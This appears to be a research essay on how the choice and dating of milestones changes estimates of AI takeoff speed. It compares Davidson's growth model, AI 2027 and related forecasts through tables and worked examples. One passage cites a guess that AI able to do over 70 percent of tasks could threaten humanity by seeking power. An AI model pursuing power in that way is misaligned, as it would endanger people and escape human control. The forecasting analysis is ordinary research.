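If the later milestone can't come first, the negative part of the range can be ruled out, but the rest is still too wide to be much use for an interval of a year. The evidence could fit both a forecast of four months and a forecast of two years. The same dating errors matter much less for an interval of ten years. Dating the milestones is therefore least informative for fast takeoffs, which people most want to distinguish.

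The date of a milestone can easily be wrong by several months. Suppose the milestone were the month in which Claude first led 10 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development. The published figures are less than 1 percent for February 2026 and 26 percent for August. If the share started at 1 percent, it passed 10 percent about two months after February if it rose by the same number of percentage points each month, or a little over four months after if it grew by the same proportion each month.

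Errors in measuring the speed-up from AI have a similar effect. If staff said that AI made them 20 times as fast when the true figure was 10, they would date AC about five months too early, assuming a doubling time of five months. The threshold is also uncertain. In the full AI Futures Model, the speed-up at AC is 32 times instead of 20, which would shift the date by another three or four months.

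The date also depends on whether unannounced AI inside a company counts. Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. If a company kept an AC secret for longer because of its commercial value, the public might not learn that takeoff had started until much of it was over.

Errors in the same direction partly cancel. If a company recognises both AC and SAR four months late, it still gets the interval right. But the delay may differ between milestones. Suppose economists recognise the 20 percent milestone two years late because firms are slow to adopt AI, but recognise the 100 percent milestone six months late because more capable AI spreads faster. They would then measure a three-year interval as 18 months.

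Researchers may be able to correct some of these errors afterwards. If companies keep copies of their old models, researchers can run those models on tests developed later and find the first model that met the standard. This would help most with AC, which depends on the abilities of one company's AI. But researchers would also need to know how fast the company's coders worked without AI, which is much harder to reconstruct once everyone uses AI.

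## How the choice of milestones changes the answer

To see how much the choice of milestones matters, it helps to hold the path of progress fixed and move only the milestones.

### One path, several intervals

In this made-up example, AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks at the start, and each further OOM of effective compute adds 20 percentage points. Going from 20 to 100 percent therefore takes 4 OOMs, or 8 years at a steady 0.5 OOMs a year.

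Now suppose that AI helps with research, so that growth starts at the same 0.5 OOMs a year but its speed doubles with each OOM. After x OOMs the speed is 0.5 × 2^x, and the time to go from x₁ to x₂ is

time = 2 × (2^(−x₁) − 2^(−x₂)) ÷ ln 2

| Milestones | Gap | Steady speed | Speed doubles with each OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100 percent | 4 OOMs | 8 years | 2.7 years |
| 20 to 80 percent | 3 OOMs | 6 years | 2.5 years |
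| 20 to 70 percent | 2.5 OOMs | 5 years | 2.4 years |
| 50 to 100 percent | 2.5 OOMs | 5 years | 0.8 years |

At a steady speed, cutting 30 percentage points from either end of the interval shortens it by three years. With acceleration, cutting them from the end shortens it by four months, while cutting them from the beginning shortens it by almost two years. Going from 20 to 30 percent takes ten months, as long as going from 50 to 100 percent.

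The *Takeoff speeds report* guesses that AI would need to be able to do more than 70 percent of cognitive tasks before it could threaten humanity's existence by seeking power. Someone who wants to know how much warning people would get might therefore end the measurement at 70 percent instead of 100. If progress is steady, that removes three of the eight years. If progress accelerates, the earlier endpoint makes little difference, and it matters more whether the warning starts at 20 percent or at 50.

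The end point matters a great deal only if the last tasks are very hard and progress stops accelerating. Suppose the first 4 OOMs take AI from automating 20 percent of tasks to automating 98 percent, and the last 2 percent require 3 more OOMs. If the speed keeps doubling, those 3 OOMs take only two months, and even an unlimited number of further OOMs would take little longer.

| What happens to the speed | 20 to 98 percent | 20 to 100 percent |
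|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling with each OOM | 2.7 years | 2.9 years |
| Stops rising at 2 OOMs a year | 3.2 years | 4.7 years |
| Falls back to 0.5 OOMs a year at 98 percent | 2.7 years | 8.7 years |

The top row is hard to believe. It has effective compute growing a hundred-millionfold a year by the time AI can do 98 percent of tasks, even though a large training run takes months. Some limit on speed seems likely, so forecasters need to say how many exceptions to full automation they allow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as large by 2035. If that is right, a measurement that waits for the last fraction of a percent would end after much of the change had happened.

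### Five intervals from one set of simulations

Davidson also measured takeoff in several ways within his own growth model. The *Monte Carlo analysis* on the model's website, which Epoch AI introduced in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, lists five intervals from the same 10,000 simulated futures.

| Interval | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100 percent of tasks in the general economy | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
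| 20 to 100 percent of tasks in software and hardware research | 1.6 years | 4.3 years | 14.6 years |
| Powerful AI short of AGI to AGI | 0.4 years | 2.4 years | 10.9 years |
| Thinking work from 2 to 10 times what people would do without new AI | 0.7 years | 2.1 years | 8.6 years |
| World economic growth from 5 to 20 percent a year | 0.7 years | 2.4 years | 12.2 years |

The longest median is about twice the shortest, whereas the slow end of each row is at least nine times the fast end. So among these five pairs, the choice of milestones matters less than how difficult AGI is to train and the other inputs Davidson is unsure about.

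Similar medians can still describe different parts of takeoff. By the formulas for output under partial automation, if AI only keeps pace with the people it replaces, it doubles the amount of thinking work when it automates 50 percent of tasks and increases it tenfold at 90 percent. If AI labour is unlimited, the thresholds are about 21 and 54 percent. The interval from 2 to 10 times could therefore cover the early part of automation or most of the later part, depending on how many copies of AI people run.

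The growth milestones may come earlier still. The simplest version of the model in the *Takeoff speeds report* leaves out bottlenecks. In that version, when effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, each percentage point of tasks that AI automates adds half a percentage point to economic growth. If growth would otherwise be 3 percent, it reaches 5 percent when AI does 4 percent of tasks and 20 percent when AI does 34 percent of tasks. With bottlenecks, AI would have to do a larger share of tasks to reach either growth rate, and slow adoption would delay both milestones. But measuring takeoff from 5 percent growth would probably give a different starting year than measuring it from AI that could do 20 percent of tasks.

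### Why takeoff looks slower in research

Davidson expects research to be easier to automate than the general economy, which is why the interval for research is longer. By the time AI can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it may already be able to do most of those in AI research. The research interval therefore starts earlier, while progress is still slow.

The median dates in the *Monte Carlo analysis* fit this explanation. AI can automate 20 percent of research tasks in late 2036, about 1.6 years before it can automate 20 percent of tasks in the economy. It can automate all research tasks in late 2042, only about 0.4 years before it can automate everything.

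The same thing happens in the illustration if AI is always one OOM ahead in research and the speed of progress was already doubling with each OOM before takeoff. The research interval is then 5.4 years and the general one 2.7. Yet AI can always do a larger share of research tasks than of other tasks, and in no year does it improve more slowly at research.

The difference is larger when AGI is easier to train. In those simulations, the medians are 3.7 years for research and 1.7 for the economy. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Davidson estimates 5 and 3 years.

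A small change of wording can matter even more than a change of sector. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the milestones as AI that can automate 20 percent and then 100 percent of jobs, but Davidson's milestones count tasks. In his toy example, every job needs 90 of 100 basic tasks. Suppose the ten tasks that each job leaves out are random. An AI that has learned 99 tasks can then do only the 10 percent of jobs that don't need the missing one. Learning the last task takes it from 10 percent of jobs to 100 percent, so it passes both milestones at once. Takeoff in this example therefore takes no time when measured in jobs, but as long as learning 80 tasks when measured in tasks.

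### Davidson's three years and AI 2027's one

Davidson expects about three years between the 20 and 100 percent milestones, and less than a year from AGI to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect about one year from superhuman coder (SC) to superintelligence. From these figures alone, AI 2027's takeoff appears three or four times as fast as Davidson's.

The two forecasts need not conflict, because an SC may arrive well after AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks. If it arrives when AI can do 50 percent, the accelerating path in the illustration leaves ten months until AI can do all of them. If superintelligence takes another few months, the time from SC to superintelligence is a little over a year, which is consistent with both forecasts. But if the SC arrives when AI can do only 20 percent of tasks, the same path takes 2.7 years just to reach 100 percent, and the forecasts conflict.

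Davidson, Kokotajlo and Lifland largely agree about the final stage. Davidson thinks the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI would probably take a month or less, and that hardware might also be improving very quickly by then. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that getting from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence would take about nine months.

Converting one forecast into the other would require information that neither provides. The most important is the share of all cognitive tasks that AI could do when the SC arrives. That share could be 15 percent or 70 percent, because an SC is defined only by its coding ability. The conversion would also require a common definition of superintelligence. Davidson describes it loosely as AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, while AI 2027 defines it by a multiple of the gap between human professionals.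 The conversion would also have to account for growth in computing power, which Davidson's model includes and the AI 2027 forecast holds fixed.

Automating work also requires enough chips to replace the workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that the fictional company OpenBrain will have computing power equal to about 10 million H100s, an Nvidia chip, in 2027. They estimate that 5 percent of it could run the equivalent of 50,000 SARs, each working 30 times as fast as the best human researchers, which amounts to the labour of 1.5 million people. At that rate, all of OpenBrain's chips could do the work of about 30 million people, and ten times as many chips could do the work of 300 million. The world has more than three billion workers. Unless ordinary jobs need much smaller models, AI in this scenario could learn to *perform* nearly every cognitive task before there were enough chips to *automate*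 20 percent of them.

In Davidson's central case, by contrast, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of an AGI by the time anyone trains one, so AI would automate tasks almost as soon as it could perform them. The right conversion between these two milestones therefore depends on how much compute it takes to train AGI.

In the AI Futures Project's simulations of its later AI Futures Model with Lifland's settings, the median time from automated coder (AC) to superintelligence is a little over three years. That is close to Davidson's median, but the similarity is weak evidence of agreement because the AI Futures interval starts from the automation of coding and ends beyond AGI.

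### Milestones that coincide or change places

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that the first SC is already an SAR. The interval between the two milestones would then be zero because one AI met both, when people had expected different AIs to meet them. A zero interval wouldn't mean that progress had become infinitely fast, and progress in the month before might have been quite ordinary.

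Milestones can also arrive in an unexpected order. An enormous number of AI copies, each somewhat short of AGI, might together replace all human thinking work before anyone had trained an AGI. This could happen because people can often make up for a smaller training run by letting a model think for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks this kind of trade could cut the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, and perhaps more.

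For this reason, Davidson specifies that the AGI in his estimate of the time to superintelligence must manage without such a trade. This makes the interval from AGI to superintelligence a slightly misleading measure of how long AI runs its own research. In the *Monte Carlo analysis*, the median date for automating all AI research is a few months before the median date for AGI, so measuring from AGI may miss the first months in which AI can do all the research.

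Such surprises become more likely when someone takes the start point from one forecast and the end point from another.

### Medians that do not add

In AI 2027, the median lengths of the three steps add up to about nine months, but the median date of superintelligence is about 13 months after the SC. A simpler example shows why.

Suppose takeoff has two steps, and each is independently equally likely to take 1, 3 or 12 months. The median for each step is 3 months, but the median total is 13 months, not 6. This is because each step has only a one in three chance of taking 12 months, but five of the nine equally likely combinations include at least one 12-month step. The gap grows with more steps, so a forecaster who splits takeoff into many short stages and adds up the medians will make it look too fast.

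The average times for the steps add up to the average total time, but averages wouldn't help here. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the human-only time of the last step goes up to a million years, so a few extreme simulations would dominate any average.

Subtracting medians is no safer. In the *Monte Carlo analysis*, the median date for 20 percent automation is 2038.3 and the median date for 100 percent is 2043.3. The difference is five years, yet the median interval is 2.9. Three invented futures show how this can happen:

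| Future | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| B | 2036 | 2037 | 1 year |
| C | 2044 | 2046 | 2 years |

The median start is 2036 and the median end is 2040, four years apart, but the median interval is two years. They differ because each median comes from a different future, the start from B, the end from A and the interval from C.

Adding "under a year" to 2.9 years therefore does not give Davidson's median time to superintelligence. To get it, he would have to simulate the whole period and take the median of the total times.

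### Forecasts with different conditions

The five-year and 2.9-year figures also differ partly because the median dates include every simulation, while the intervals include only those in which AI can automate the whole economy before 2100. The *Monte Carlo analysis* gives an 89 percent chance of AI reaching that capability by then.

Suppose the missing 11 percent of futures all had very long intervals. The 80th percentile of all futures would then be about the 90th percentile of the ones Davidson counts, because 80 ÷ 89 is about 0.9. That would raise it from 7.6 years to 12.5. The median would move much less, to around 3.5 years. So leaving these futures out hardly affects the median, which is the figure usually quoted, but it makes the forecast a poor guide to how likely a very slow takeoff is.

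AI 2027's interval has stricter conditions. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the SC arrives in March 2027 and that nobody uses more computing power for training after that. Their estimate of "about a year" is for an SC that arrives this early, and it may not apply to one that arrives in 2032. By then companies would have many more chips, which might speed up the next steps. But a late arrival might also be a sign that AI research is hard to automate, and the remaining steps might be hard too.

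Davidson's interval averages over futures in which AGI arrives anywhere from the 2020s to 2100, so it is probably too long to attach to a forecast of AGI in 2030. Davidson's runs in which AGI is easier to build are a better match. Comparing two intervals fairly requires knowing what each forecaster assumed about the date of AGI, the supply of chips and whether takeoff finishes at all.

### Whether AI automates its own research first

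AI 2027's milestones make most sense if AI automates AI research before most other work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that the order would probably be different, and that most of AI's value would come from doing ordinary work across the economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise and reply to this argument.

Erdil and Barnett point out that, by economists' estimates, research and development explains only about 20 percent of the growth in what workers produce per hour. Most of the rest comes from giving each worker more equipment. They also think AI research needs such a broad set of skills that AI might automate it after most other jobs.

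Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of AI's value may eventually come from outside research, but they expect research to unlock huge new capabilities in a short time first. Their argument is stronger on this point, because the 20 percent figure measures where value comes from, not which work AI takes over first. Davidson's model shows how both can be true. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that AI will initially raise world output more by producing goods and services than by doing general research, because doubling the inputs to production doubles output at once, while doubling the inputs to research only doubles the speed at which technology improves.

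The argument about skills is stronger. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research draws on many abilities that would be useful elsewhere, but they still expect AI to automate AI research early because AI companies have the strongest incentive to automate it, they can easily get data about the work, and the work is almost entirely cognitive. They add that coding has already been one of the jobs most open to automation.

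The evidence since then supports them about the start of the process. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026, when AI had probably not reached 20 percent of cognitive tasks in the economy. But coding and well-specified experiments are the parts of research that people expected AI to take over early. Erdil and Barnett's argument is mostly about the rest of the job, such as judging which line of research is worth a year of work. If that takes nearly every skill people have, AI could reach 20 percent of research before it reaches 20 percent of cognitive tasks in the economy, and still reach 100 percent of research late.

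The order matters because research feeds back into AI progress more directly than other work does. In an early version of the *Takeoff speeds report* model, once AI has automated about 25 percent of the tasks in software and hardware, it contributes more to progress in those fields than growing human investment does. For spending on chips, which depends on the whole economy, the threshold is about 45 percent. Bottlenecks would raise both thresholds somewhat.

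In the illustration, the accelerating path assumes that AI helps with research from the start. If AI spread through offices and shops while researchers got little help, progress would look more like the steady path, and going from 20 to 100 percent would take closer to 8 years than 2.7. The interval from SC to superintelligence might still be short, because an SC would arrive late, when AI could already do most other work. So Erdil and Barnett's order could make Davidson's takeoff much slower and leave AI 2027's interval almost unchanged. That interval would be long too only if they are also right that the need for experiments and data will soon limit software progress.

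Epoch AI's *GATE* reflects some of the same views. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, investment drives software research in GATE, whereas in Davidson's model better software leads directly to more research. GATE also caps software by default at 10,000 times its present efficiency, which they consider far too low. Davidson's default cap is a trillion times. A 10,000-fold gain is 4 orders of magnitude, just enough to cross Davidson's central estimate of the effective compute gap through better software alone, with no further software gains available to reach superintelligence.

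### Looking back from full automation

Davidson describes the world at fixed times before full automation, which doesn't require choosing a start point. The table gives the median time each quantity takes to double.

| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.1 years | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.3 years |
| Software efficiency | 2.9 years | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 0.2 years |
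| World output | 21.1 years | 8.4 years | 2.4 years | 0.7 years |

In the model's median results, the world economy is growing by a little over 3 percent a year ten years before full automation, which is normal. It is growing by almost 9 percent five years before and by about a third two years before, and it more than doubles in the last year. These figures are almost certainly too high, because the model has no delay between developing an AI and putting it to work. Each median is also calculated separately, so there may not be a single simulation that matches all of them.

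This picture shows the acceleration better than a single interval can. In it, hardware and software improve only slightly faster five years before the end than ten years before, and most of the speedup comes in the last two years.

But the answer depends more heavily on the end point. In the version of the illustration where progress slows down at 98 percent, AI can already do 98 percent of tasks six years before it can do all of them. If the last tasks are easy, AI can do less than 20 percent of tasks five years before it can do all of them. "Five years before full automation" would therefore describe two very different situations. That description is also of little use as a warning, because people living through takeoff can't know how many years are left.

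The *Takeoff speeds report* includes a measure that compares how long world output takes to double with how long the next doubling takes, so it needs no start or end milestone. If successive doublings took 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls takeoff fast if any ratio is 4 or more, and slow if the ratios are 2 or less. The ratios have all been below 2 since 1913, and were about 2 to 3 between 1100 and 1913. His best guess is that the transition to advanced AI will include a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 before the ratios settle slightly below 2. Comparing doubling times is less arbitrary than picking two growth rates, but harder to picture.

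### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from a single milestone, the full automation of AI research, and estimates how much progress would follow. The result can be expressed as how many years of ordinary AI progress would fit into one calendar year. According to the AI Futures Project, the paper's approach relies mainly on how quickly new algorithms have reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

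Shortly before that, Kokotajlo and Lifland reported an estimate from Davidson's forthcoming work, which gave a 50 percent chance that three years of normal progress, or roughly 3 to 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, would happen in one year. This measure doesn't require a definition of superintelligence. It also draws on experience, since most people who use AI have some sense of how much it improved in the last three years.

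It can also make forecasts easier to compare. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median human-only times from SAR to superintelligence add up to 114 years, and they expect that progress to take about nine months. The gap between this forecast and one of three years of progress in one year is smaller than it looks, because the 114 years are years of work by a fixed number of people with a fixed number of chips, while normal progress comes from research effort that keeps growing.

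In their calculation, what matters is the total amount of research ever done, which has to grow from 15 years' worth to about 129, or 8.6 times. If that total normally grows at a continuous rate of 20 to 25 percent a year, as Davidson assumes for software research, the same increase would take about 9 to 11 years. Software accounts for only about half of normal AI progress, so this is equivalent to 4 or 5 years of progress overall. Four or five years in nine months is still considerably faster than three years in twelve, but the two forecasts are much closer than 114 and 3 suggest. (The conversion is rough, and it uses sums of medians.)

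The measure's weakness is that it depends on what someone chooses as a normal year of progress. Gaining 3 to 4 OOMs in three years means growing by at least 1 OOM a year. Davidson's simple 2023 calculation, which left out help from AI, had effective compute growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year. At that pace, the same 3 to 4 OOMs would count as six to eight years of progress. If AI is already speeding up research, as METR found at Anthropic, a normal year taken from 2026 contains more progress than one taken from 2022, so each year of the same explosion counts as fewer normal years.
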